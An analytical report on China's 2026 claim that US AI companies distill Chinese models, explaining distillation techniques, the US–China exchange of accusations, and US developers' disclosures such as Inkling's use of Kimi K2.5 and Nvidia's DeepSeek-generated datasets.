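# China's claim that US companies train AI models on the outputs of Chinese models

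## What distillation is, and how the dispute reached July 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said on 27 July 2026 that many US artificial intelligence companies had distilled Chinese models, meaning they had trained their own models on the Chinese models' outputs. Days earlier, US officials had accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, of distilling a model made by the American company Anthropic, and had threatened sanctions.

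Distillation is a technique that Chinese and American AI developers routinely use, mostly on their own models. Whether China's claim holds depends a good deal on how broadly distillation is defined, because American companies use Chinese models in several ways, only some of which are distillation.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the theory of distillation, traces the method to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used large models to produce synthetic data and trained small classifiers on it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to move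 what a cumbersome model had learned into a small one that a company could afford to run for many users.

They saw that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. A model that sorts pictures gives some probability to every label, including the ones it rejects. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The ordinary training label ("BMW") contains none of this information, but a student that learns to match the teacher's probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalizes.

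In practice a model computes a score for each possible answer, and a function called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Suppose that a teacher has to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into a ..." and that only three words are possible. The student, early in its training, cannot yet tell a cup from a mug:

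| Word | Teacher's score | Teacher at T=1 | Teacher at T=2 | Student's score | Student at T=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.38 |
| mug | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.38 |
| shoe | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.23 |

The two less likely words together get a third of the probability at T=1 and almost half at T=2, so the higher temperature gives them more influence on the student's training. The effect can be much larger with real teachers, which are often nearly certain of one answer. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Probabilities that small have almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 20, which they used in one experiment, the 3 gets about half the weight of the 2 and the 7 about a third, so the student can learn which 2s look like 3s.

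The student then trains to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (1−a) · cross-entropy with the true answer + a · T² · KL(teacher‖student)

Cross-entropy with the true answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the right word, at T=1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with both at the higher temperature. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all the words, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much smaller weight on the true answer than on the second part. They wrote the second part as a cross-entropy too, which differs from KL only by an amount the student cannot change. Raising the temperature reduces the second part's effect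 on the student's training by a factor of roughly T², so multiplying that part by T² keeps the balance roughly the same when the temperature changes.

If the true word is "cup", the student in the table gives it a probability of 0.42 at T=1, and the first part of the loss is 0.862. The divergence at T=2 is 0.031, which becomes 0.124 when multiplied by T², or 4. With a = 0.9, the total loss is 0.1 × 0.862 + 0.9 × 0.124, or about 0.198. The total matters less than the direction in which each part pushes the student. Training on the true answer alone pushes "mug" towards zero, and pushes it down harder than "shoe" because the student currently rates "mug" higher. The teacher's figures push "mug" down only until it reaches 0.31, and keep it above "shoe".

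Distillation can make a small model much more accurate. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the larger one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the larger network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

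### Training on text the teacher wrote

A language model makes this kind of choice for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, so a developer can apply the formula above at every position in a text. Most of what people now call distillation is simpler. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them word by word. This is called supervised fine-tuning. It is a stage of post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. In a tutorial, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, calls the teacher's words "hard targets" and its probabilities "soft targets".

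Hard targets contain less information per word. In the tea example, the teacher, writing at T=1, produces "cup" about two times in three, "mug" one time in four and "shoe" one time in eleven. Each sentence gives the student only one of these words, so it needs many such sentences to learn the proportions. Developers compensate by using more text. According to a lecture by Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models, Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for teaching models to reason, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Most of that growth came from longer answers, which went from around 190 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000.

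Some researchers would keep the word for the first method. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's February 2026 essay for Interconnects, says the present practice is better understood as synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model rather than by people. This report uses "distillation" for both methods because the governments and companies in the dispute do, and their claims should be judged by what they mean by the word.

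Distillation does not require the teacher to be the larger and more capable model, although it usually is. Newspaper definitions usually include that condition, as The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026) does. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that teams building fully open reasoning models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. So the Chinese claim is not absurd just because the leading American models are stronger than the Chinese ones. A US developer could still have good reason to learn from a weaker model, especially one whose internals it can examine.

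Distillation can involve a few thousand of another model's answers or a few million, so knowing that a model was distilled also doesn't establish how much of its ability came from the teacher. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on another model's answers helps most when a developer enters a new domain and needs a starting point. The developer then uses more data, filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

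### Open weights and closed services

Which method a developer can use depends on its access to the teacher. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, under the terms of its licence. Kimi K3 comes with Moonshot's own licence, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service and on the owner's terms.

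Someone who runs the weights can read the teacher's score for every token at every position, and so can use soft or hard targets. A closed service usually returns only the text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these two situations white-box and black-box, and notes that the usual white-box methods fail with models such as GPT-5 because the student's developer cannot access the teacher's scores or internal states. Closed services may also withhold part of the text. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is valuable training material. Open-weight reasoning models show their reasoning. Google's Gemini did too at first but quickly stopped, which Interconnects suggests was probably for fear of distillation.

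The standard white-box distillation methods compare probabilities token by token. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that, as a result, they need a vocabulary that teacher and student share. Even with open weights, an American company whose model splits words into different tokens from Kimi's cannot directly compare the two sets of probabilities, and would probably train on Kimi's text output instead. That may be why distillation usually relies on text even when the weights are freely available.

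A company that runs a closed service has records of who sent it which prompts, but the maker of an open-weight model has no such records when people run downloaded copies on their own machines. Moonshot or Alibaba could see heavy use of their own paid services, but not an American laboratory generating a million answers in its own data center. Evidence for the Chinese claim therefore has to come largely from other sources, mainly US developers' disclosures and the models themselves.

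### Four relations between models

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from using "distillation" for any way one model can derive from another. The term is being applied to at least four different practices.

The first is distillation, which is training on a model's outputs. A recent example is Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, the company did Inkling's main training independently but began its supervised fine-tuning with data written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers also often have a model rewrite or clean up existing documents before training on them. This is distillation too, because the new model still learns to predict the other model's words. Interconnects counts most distillation as benign work of this sort.

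Developers can also take an existing model, called the base model, and train its weights further. A US company might download a Chinese model, train it on its own programming data and sell the result under a new name. Such a product derives far more from the Chinese model than a distilled student would, because it starts as a complete copy. However, this is not distillation, because it does not require a teacher to produce answers or a second model to learn to imitate them. Hinton and colleagues made much the same distinction when they separated the knowledge in a model, which they understood as a mapping from inputs to outputs, from the particular weights that hold it. Distillation transfers that mapping to new weights, while training a base model further starts from the existing ones. An American product built on Chinese weights is therefore evidence of dependence on China but not of distillation,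 although a company may do both.

It is harder to decide whether using one model to grade or filter another's work counts as distillation. If a Chinese model picks the best of ten answers written by an American model, and the American model is then trained on that answer, it learns from its own text and takes only a judgement from the Chinese model. On a strict definition, this is not distillation. Anthropic used a wider definition in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling Claude. The accusation covered tasks in which Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which grading plainly is distillation. The student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. When those grades come from the teacher's own probabilities,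 the student learns to match the teacher as in the 2015 formula, but on text the student wrote. A sensible rule is to count grading as distillation when it trains the student to answer as the teacher would, and to exclude scores that only separate good work from bad. If Anthropic's wider definition is used instead, it should apply to American developers as well.

Copying a published design is the easiest case to classify, and it is not distillation. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot released K3's weights with a technical report and three pieces of its training software. An American engineer who builds a similar network from the report has learned from Moonshot, but the new network starts with nothing that K3 learned in training. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis that blurs this distinction,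 in which abilities taken from US models spread among Chinese laboratories through published architectural techniques and open-weight releases. Of the two, only the weights could pass on such abilities.

### From the April memorandum to 27 July

American companies made the accusation before their government did. Anthropic's report of February 2026 named three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" (quoted in PBS, 2026) of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American AI systems. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the charge could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. On 24 April, according to Just Security, the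 State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies and sent a formal message to Beijing.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Its performance surprised the American industry, and the company promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect the model or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

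The US government responded the following week. On Tuesday 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration would look into whether Chinese models were derived from American ones, and that it could impose sanctions, MeriTalk reported. On Wednesday, Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Fable was then Anthropic's newest model, about a month old. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed it to original improvements in the model's architecture, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster's Chinese service.

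Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. He objected only to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing proprietary technology. In *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Axios interpreted this as the start of a policy that distinguishes small-scale or authorized distillation from distillation that involves fraudulent accounts, evasion or terms-of-service violations.

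The commerce ministry answered on Monday 27 July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls this the Chinese government's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day, so American developers could download the model at the center of the dispute.

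## What the commerce ministry said in July and September

A commerce ministry spokesperson made the claim on 27 July, in one sentence of an answer to a reporter. According to CSET's translation, the spokesperson said that, "as we understand it", many American AI companies "have distilled from China's models for their own R&D and training". The spokesperson named no company or model and gave no figure, date or source.

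### The July sentence

"As we understand it" translates 据了解, a stock phrase in official and journalistic Chinese for introducing information without giving its source. The phrase has no subject, and CSET's translator added the "we". MOFCOM's own English version has "it is understood that", as does the translation in Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics that printed the Chinese text alongside. The phrase commits the ministry to less than a plain assertion would, although a Chinese reader would not necessarily read it as expressing doubt.

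The rest of the sentence is more definite. The ministry used the verb 蒸馏, the technical term for distillation, so it claimed that American companies distill China's models, not just that they use them or build products on their weights. It did not explain how broadly it meant the word, though.

The ministry did not mention theft, secrecy or broken terms in the sentence, and it asked for no remedy. Just before the sentence, it praised Chinese companies' progress in fields such as front-end coding (programming the parts of a website or app that users see). Just after, it cited American startups and multinationals that want to keep access to Chinese models. In this context, the sentence is partly a boast that Chinese models are now good enough for Americans to learn from. The ministry accused Washington of "double standards" in the preceding paragraph of its statement, but did not explicitly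 connect that charge to this sentence.

### How news reports changed the claim

Agence France-Presse (AFP) quoted the sentence accurately, but its story opened by saying that Beijing had accused US companies of using "Chinese examples" to train their models. Editors then repeated that phrase in headlines, including Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* and Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The Straits Times also used "Chinese examples" in its headline, but titled the web page "China accuses US AI firms of using its data". The web address of the Deccan Chronicle article also contains "chinese-data".

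"Examples" is defensible, because a student model learns from examples that its teacher model generated. "Data" changes the claim, because people who read that American companies are using China's data will probably think of text copied from Chinese websites or of Chinese users' personal information. The ministry mentioned neither, and either would raise copyright or privacy questions that have little to do with distillation.

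The version of Reuters' report that ran as The Express Tribune's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) leads with the ministry's phrase "AI hegemonism" and its threat of countermeasures, and omits the claim about American companies. The technology site The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures* also omits it. *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, includes the claim in English but omits the charge of double standards.

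### A source and a scale in September

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The commerce ministry answered the next day, at greater length than in July. Sinocism again published the Chinese text with a translation.

| | 27 July | 9 September |
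|---|---|---|
| US companies concerned | "Many" | US companies, with no number |
| Source for the claim | None | The companies' own reports on developing their models |
| Extent of the distillation | Not stated | 大量, "in large quantities" or "extensively" |
| View of distillation | Cites US multinationals that call it widely used | Calls it a neutral technique that developers worldwide use |
| Accusation the ministry rejects | "Relying on" distillation and stealing US intellectual property | "Industrial-scale" distillation |

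English translations differ on 大量, the word for scale. In the Chinese text it comes directly before the verb "distill", so it describes how much distilling the companies do. Sinocism translates this as "extensive distillation of Chinese models". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) instead refers to "the distillation of a large number of Chinese models", which makes 大量 a count of models. Xinhua's English has "some U.S. enterprises" where the Chinese has only 美企, "US companies". *US accuses China of copying its AI models*, from the Bahraini newspaper GDN Online, also has "some" but keeps "extensively".

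These differences affect what would count as proof. Evidence that an American developer trained on billions of words from one Chinese model would support only the Chinese wording. If the developer instead took a few hundred answers from each of a dozen Chinese models, that would support only Xinhua's English version. The ministry set no threshold for "large" in either version.

The September claim is easier to check than the July one, because anyone can open a published report and see which models the developer used. It may also be narrower, since a few detailed disclosures would be enough to support it, whereas in July the ministry described a practice of "many" companies. Because the ministry now relied on what American companies had chosen to publish, it could hardly suggest that those companies had been hiding anything.

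The ministry also stated outright the argument it had only implied in July. It said that China's open-source models (its term for what are mostly open-weight models) are available to companies everywhere, including American ones, and that the American companies disclose extensive distillation of them in their reports. It said the United States nonetheless smears the same common practice as an attack when Chinese companies engage in it, and called this a textbook example of double standards.

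The ministry also defended distillation on its merits. It said the technique helps models learn more efficiently and can narrow the gap between developing and rich countries. It accused Washington of trying to protect an American monopoly in computing power and data. The reasoning is presumably that distillation lets a developer with fewer chips catch up with one that has more, so restricting it favors whoever has the most chips. But distillation's usefulness to latecomers doesn't settle whether they need the consent of the teacher model's owner.

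### Does the ministry deny that Chinese companies distill?

The Chinese wording of the July statement is narrower on two points than CSET's translators suggest in their introduction. They write that the ministry "flatly rejects" the notion that Chinese companies have distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Together, those two positions would come close to a contradiction.

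In July the ministry accused US officials of 扣帽子, literally "putting hats on" Chinese companies, which means pinning damaging labels on them. The labels were "relying on" distillation and "stealing" American intellectual property, and the ministry said these actions had no basis in fact. The CSET and Sinocism translations both keep "relying on" (依靠). In MOFCOM's English version, which omits it, US officials "slapped labels such as 'distillation'" on Chinese companies. A Chinese company that got some of its training data from Claude, but most of its model's ability from its own work, could agree with the whole Chinese text but would have more difficulty agreeing with the English.

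A single verb is weak evidence of what the ministry meant. The ministry also wrote "so-called" and put distillation in quotation marks, which suggests a broader rejection, and it published both versions itself. But the two facts it cited against the accusation also concern dependence. It said that the Chinese models came out very soon after the leading American ones, and that some of them already lead in capability. If a model appears only weeks after the one it supposedly copied, its developer had little time to collect that model's answers and train on them. If it also outperforms that model, it must have learned something from another source.

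Neither fact rules out distillation as one of several factors. The release dates also don't matter for older American models, whose answers a Chinese developer could have been collecting for a year or more. In February, five months before Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, The Express Tribune noted.

In July, the ministry said that large American multinationals consider distillation widespread. It did not make that claim in its own voice, and it did not say that Chinese companies use distillation.

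The ministry went further in September. After rejecting the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation, it said that model developers all over the world use the technique. This implied that Chinese developers distill models, though not that they distill American ones. The ministry later complained about American threats of sanctions over Chinese companies' "distillation activities" (蒸馏行为), this time without "so-called" or quotation marks. It also objected to regional restrictions in American user agreements, which suggests that Chinese companies want to use those services. The ministry did not say in either statement that no Chinese company has trained on an American model's outputs.

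The foreign ministry had been blunter. At its regular press conference on 24 April 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked about the White House's accusation of "industrial-scale stealing", and the spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it groundless and a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. In Xinhua's account, which China Daily published as *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), the wording is "utterly groundless". Guo did not say that American companies distill Chinese models.

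AFP asked about Moonshot at the foreign ministry's press conference on 23 July 2026. Lin Jian replied that Chinese AI comes from self-reliance and open cooperation, and that China opposes the politicization of technology. Lin neither denied the accusation nor mentioned Moonshot. The commerce ministry's statement four days later was the "first direct" response only in a loose sense, because it did not name Moonshot or Kimi K3 either.

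At the foreign ministry's press conference on 9 September 2026, Mao Ning urged the United States to stop "leveling false allegations to smear China". The same day, the commerce ministry argued that distillation is normal. The two positions are compatible because AFP had asked Mao about "stealing the capabilities" of American models. An official could consistently hold that Chinese companies distill as everyone else does, that they do not depend on it, and that it is not theft. Lawyers call this arguing in the alternative, which means denying an act while also arguing that it would have been allowed. This defense leaves open what Moonshot did with Claude's answers.

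### How commentators read the statements

Several Chinese commentators took the July statement as turning the accusation back on American companies, and some made the accusation harsher. Li Daili's (2026) article for the technology site IT168, *模型"套娃"引发AI战，中国反指美国窃取*, describes a dramatic reversal, and its headline says that China is accusing the US of theft in return. Li wrote that the ministry had said American companies were "secretly" (偷偷) distilling Chinese models. The ministry had mentioned neither theft nor secrecy, and a company has little need for secrecy when it downloads a model that its maker has published for everyone. The article also celebrates open-source development as a two-way exchange, which fits badly with its headline.

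*真相* (2026), a commentary published on 28 July by the state-run China News Service, repeated the claim as fact, without the ministry's qualifier 据了解 ("it is understood"). It added an example: a new Anthropic model had called itself Alibaba's Qwen when asked about its identity. That alone is weak evidence, since a model can pick up such a sentence from ordinary web pages. The commentary also compared the Americans to a thief who cries "stop thief". This comparison assumes that distillation is theft, yet the same commentary calls distillation common industry practice and rejects the word "theft" for what Chinese companies do.

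After the September statement, the state newspaper Global Times published *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chen and Li wrote that Washington had "deliberately avoided addressing similar practices by its own firms", citing the commerce ministry's July claim as support. They also quoted Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, on an "evident double standard". They did not show that the practices are similar, which is the point in dispute.

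A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国三大安全机构，盯上中国AI蒸馏* (2026), makes a better case because it names a company, Nvidia. Nvidia has said publicly that it used Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 to generate training data, and it called R1 a teacher model. The commentary argues that Washington accuses only Chinese companies, although US companies use the same technique. But it also cites an open letter in which Microsoft, Nvidia and others warn against confusing lawful distillation with misappropriation, a distinction US officials also accept.

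English-language coverage mostly did not treat the statements as a counter-accusation. The Next Web presented the July statement as a warning of retaliation and a defense of a widely used technique. Its later article, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, called Mao Ning's reply "a diplomatic answer to a technical document". The American agencies had named six companies and the models each had allegedly targeted. Neither Mao nor the commerce ministry, in its much longer answer, addressed these details. The ministry also did not discuss the allegation that the companies had shared accounts bought in bulk.

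### What the claim would prove if it were true

The American accusation could be true even if many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Whether Nvidia trained a model on Qwen's answers has no bearing on whether Moonshot trained one on Claude's. If developers all over the world distill, as the ministry said in September, Moonshot probably does too, which makes the accusation slightly more plausible. To show that the accusation is false, the ministry would need evidence about Moonshot itself, such as records of where K3's training data came from. Its points about release dates and leading capabilities are the right kind of argument, but they are weak.

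The claim gives more support to the view that distillation is legitimate. Companies that describe a practice in their own published reports are evidently not ashamed of it, and they expect other developers to accept it. But US officials already concede this point. Kratsios did so in July, and the September advisory also called distillation a legitimate and useful research technique, as Chen and Li acknowledged. American companies commonly train on open-weight models, but this does not show that a developer may train on a closed model when its owner forbids it.

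The ministry itself cited the claim as evidence of a double standard. That charge holds only if the American and Chinese cases are alike in the ways that matter. The US government says that what matters is how a developer gets the outputs. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". By that rule, the American companies did nothing wrong, even by the ministry's own account. The ministry said that Chinese developers had opened their models to American companies and that this helped the Americans' research. It did not accuse the companies of using false accounts or breaking a licence.

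The ministry could respond that the terms of access should not matter so much, and its September complaint about unfair user agreements suggests this argument. If a ban on Chinese users is unreasonable, getting around it looks less like theft. But the American companies' use of Chinese models doesn't support this argument, because those models came without such a ban.

Later American actions could also prove the ministry right. AFP reported in July that Washington was considering banning or restricting foreign open-source models, which developers often build with distillation. If the government restricted Chinese models because they were distilled, without asking how their makers had obtained the training data, and left American distilled models alone, it would be applying a double standard by its own rule. It would also be doing so if it sanctioned a Chinese company that had only done what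 Nvidia did.

The best existing argument for a double standard concerns copyright lawsuits rather than the use of Chinese models. Li Daili and The Next Web both point out that American AI companies are being sued for training on copyrighted material without permission. The owners of that material object, as Anthropic does to Moonshot. The Next Web reports the advisory's answer that evading access controls differs from copying what is openly on the web, and considers the distinction real but narrower than the advisory suggests. A company that defends its own use of unlicensed books will find it harder to explain why its model's answers deserve more protection than those books.

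The main coverage of the claim about US companies includes no American reply. AFP's story, which carried the claim, quotes no official or company in response, and the Reuters and Next Web articles of July do not mention it. The lack of a denial is at most a weak admission, because the ministry named no company in July, so none had a specific charge to answer, and in September it cited reports that the companies had published themselves.

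## What US developers report about training on Chinese outputs

In September the commerce ministry based its claim on what American companies publish about their own models. Several of these companies have reported training on Chinese models' outputs. A prominent case appeared twelve days before the ministry first made the claim.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model on 15 July 2026. According to the launch post, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on "synthetic data generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5".

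The company calls this step a bootstrap and says it took "a small fraction of compute". It says most of the compute went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made over 30 million attempts at tasks. The post does not make clear whether the fraction is of all training compute or only of post-training compute. Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, takes it to mean post-training compute.

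The post doesn't give the number of examples or tokens used in the bootstrap. The word "including" also doesn't specify how much of the data Kimi generated, which could be nearly all or very little, and the unnamed models could be Chinese or American.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed the Kimi data in the "final training phase", which is accurate if that means post-training as a whole, but the data was used at the start of post-training. In the Chinese press, 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* cited the Financial Times and mentioned both Kimi's data and an architecture modeled on DeepSeek-V3 in its headline. Thinking Machines acknowledges both, but only the use of Kimi's data is distillation.

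An initial imitation stage can matter a great deal even if it uses a small fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning teaches a model little about a task it never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. Suppose a model tries each task 16 times. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will solve only about 1.6% of the tasks at least once. If imitation first raises its success rate to one in ten, it will solve about 81% of them at least once, which gives it successes to learn from. These numbers are invented, but they show why developers use imitation before reinforcement learning.

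The company's benchmark results allow a rough comparison between student and teacher:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0% | 50.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 77.6% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 63.8% | 51.3% |
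| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 70.2% |

Inkling does clearly better than Kimi on the last two tests, so it must have learned something there that it did not get by copying Kimi. The near-ties are harder to interpret. They could reflect what Inkling learned from Kimi, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also gets 86.7% on GPQA Diamond, and models of the same generation often have similar scores. The scores also come from a mix of outside testers, developers' reports and Thinking Machines' runs. A better test would be to train a second Inkling without the bootstrap but with the same reinforcement learning. The launch post reports no such experiment.

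### The formal documents disclose less than the blog post

Thinking Machines published several other documents about Inkling's training data. Someone who read only those would not learn that Kimi was involved.

| Document | What it discloses about synthetic data | Models it names |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Used for the first supervised fine-tuning | Kimi K2.5, among others |
| Model card | Some data was "synthetically generated or augmented" | None |
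| EU training summary | Models generated examples, and helped with augmentation and evaluation | None |
| General data statement | The company "generates and uses synthetic data" | None |

The most striking of these is Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), an EU form on which providers are supposed to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated their synthetic data. Kimi K2.5 was on the market, but the company answered that it had used "internal models and third party models". It is unlikely to have meant to hide Kimi, which it named in its launch post on the same date, but the answer shows how little a company may disclose in a document written for regulators.

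The summary also mentions using outside models for evaluation, a use that the launch post does not connect with Kimi. If a third-party model only scored examples, that would not be distillation under the narrower definition. The company does not say which models it used for which purpose.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the sources of the training data in two sentences. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) calls the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories and reports "almost nothing of interest" in the general data statement it links to. Nvidia, which also hosts the model, lists the size of the text training data as "undisclosed" in *thinkingmachines inkling*, although the launch post gives a total for all media.

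Thinking Machines Lab used Inkling to train its next model, Inkling-Small. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that an earlier version of the smaller model was post-trained partly by on-policy distillation, with Inkling grading the text it produced. Inkling-Small could therefore have acquired anything that Inkling retained from Kimi. A disclosure that named only the immediate teacher would list Inkling, an American model, and omit Kimi.

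Thinking Machines apparently intends to stop relying on other developers' models. The company promised a "fully self-contained" post-training process for its next generation, according to the trade-press report *thinking machines launches inkling to challenge chinese open source dominance*. That generation was released on 5 November. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) credits the gains to improvements at every step, including more efficient pre-training and one large reinforcement learning run. It mentions a better "synthetic coding data pipeline" but doesn't name the model that writes the data, which leaves open whether the process is self-contained.

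### Nvidia's datasets

Nvidia discloses far more, because it publishes much of its training data as well as its models. Its use of Chinese teacher models is also much larger than any use Thinking Machines has quantified.

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia released Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1, which lists the model that generated each answer. Nvidia assembled the dataset for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5.

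| Subject | Examples | Model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 20,662,167 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Mathematics | 2,044,407 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Programming | 1,896,395 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Chat | 746,622 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Use of software tools | 310,051 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |

Chinese models wrote all 25,659,642 answers. DeepSeek's model wrote 24,602,969 (95.9%), and Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote the other 1,056,673 (4.1%).

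That figure covers only the answers, not the questions, which Nvidia took from public collections or generated separately. It counts examples regardless of length, although a long piece of reasoning about a physics problem gives a student model far more text to learn from than a short chat reply. It also describes one dataset, not everything that went into the finished model. Nvidia built the model on Meta's Llama, which had already learned from trillions of tokens, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

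This case is unusually clear because the model started from the weights of Llama, an American model, so the Chinese contribution came through the training data. Nvidia built some of its other models on Chinese weights.

The number of examples is about seven and a half times the 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic linked to Moonshot. The ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because an exchange in a company's logs and an example in a finished dataset are different units. But if millions of answers make distillation "industrial-scale", Nvidia's was too, and only how each company got its answers can distinguish the two cases.

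Nvidia has also trained models to imitate a Chinese model's answers without using reinforcement learning. For OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a family of four models released in July 2025, it collected about five million solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Nvidia started from Qwen weights, so nearly all of these models' ability came through a Chinese model at some stage, apart from what Nvidia contributed by choosing the problems and filtering the answers.

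Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra, released earlier in 2025, on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The model scored about 76% on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5% for R1. Nvidia's researchers argued that imitation alone tends to limit a student model to its teacher's level and that reinforcement learning can take it past that level. The result further weakens the commerce ministry's argument based on Chinese models' lead, since a model can rely heavily on a teacher early in its post-training and still surpass it.

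For other models, the published totals do not show how much of the data came from Chinese models. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the company used roughly 90 billion tokens in post-training, mostly in single questions and answers with the reasoning written out. That total combines all data sources, so calculating the Chinese share would require a breakdown by teacher model and by length.

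Nvidia also used outputs of Chinese models in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to reword web pages for Nemotron-CC-v2, part of the pre-training data it released with Nemotron Nano 2. This rewording counts as distillation, but most of the facts come from the original pages. A model trained this way depends less on Chinese outputs than one that learns to solve problems from DeepSeek's worked solutions.

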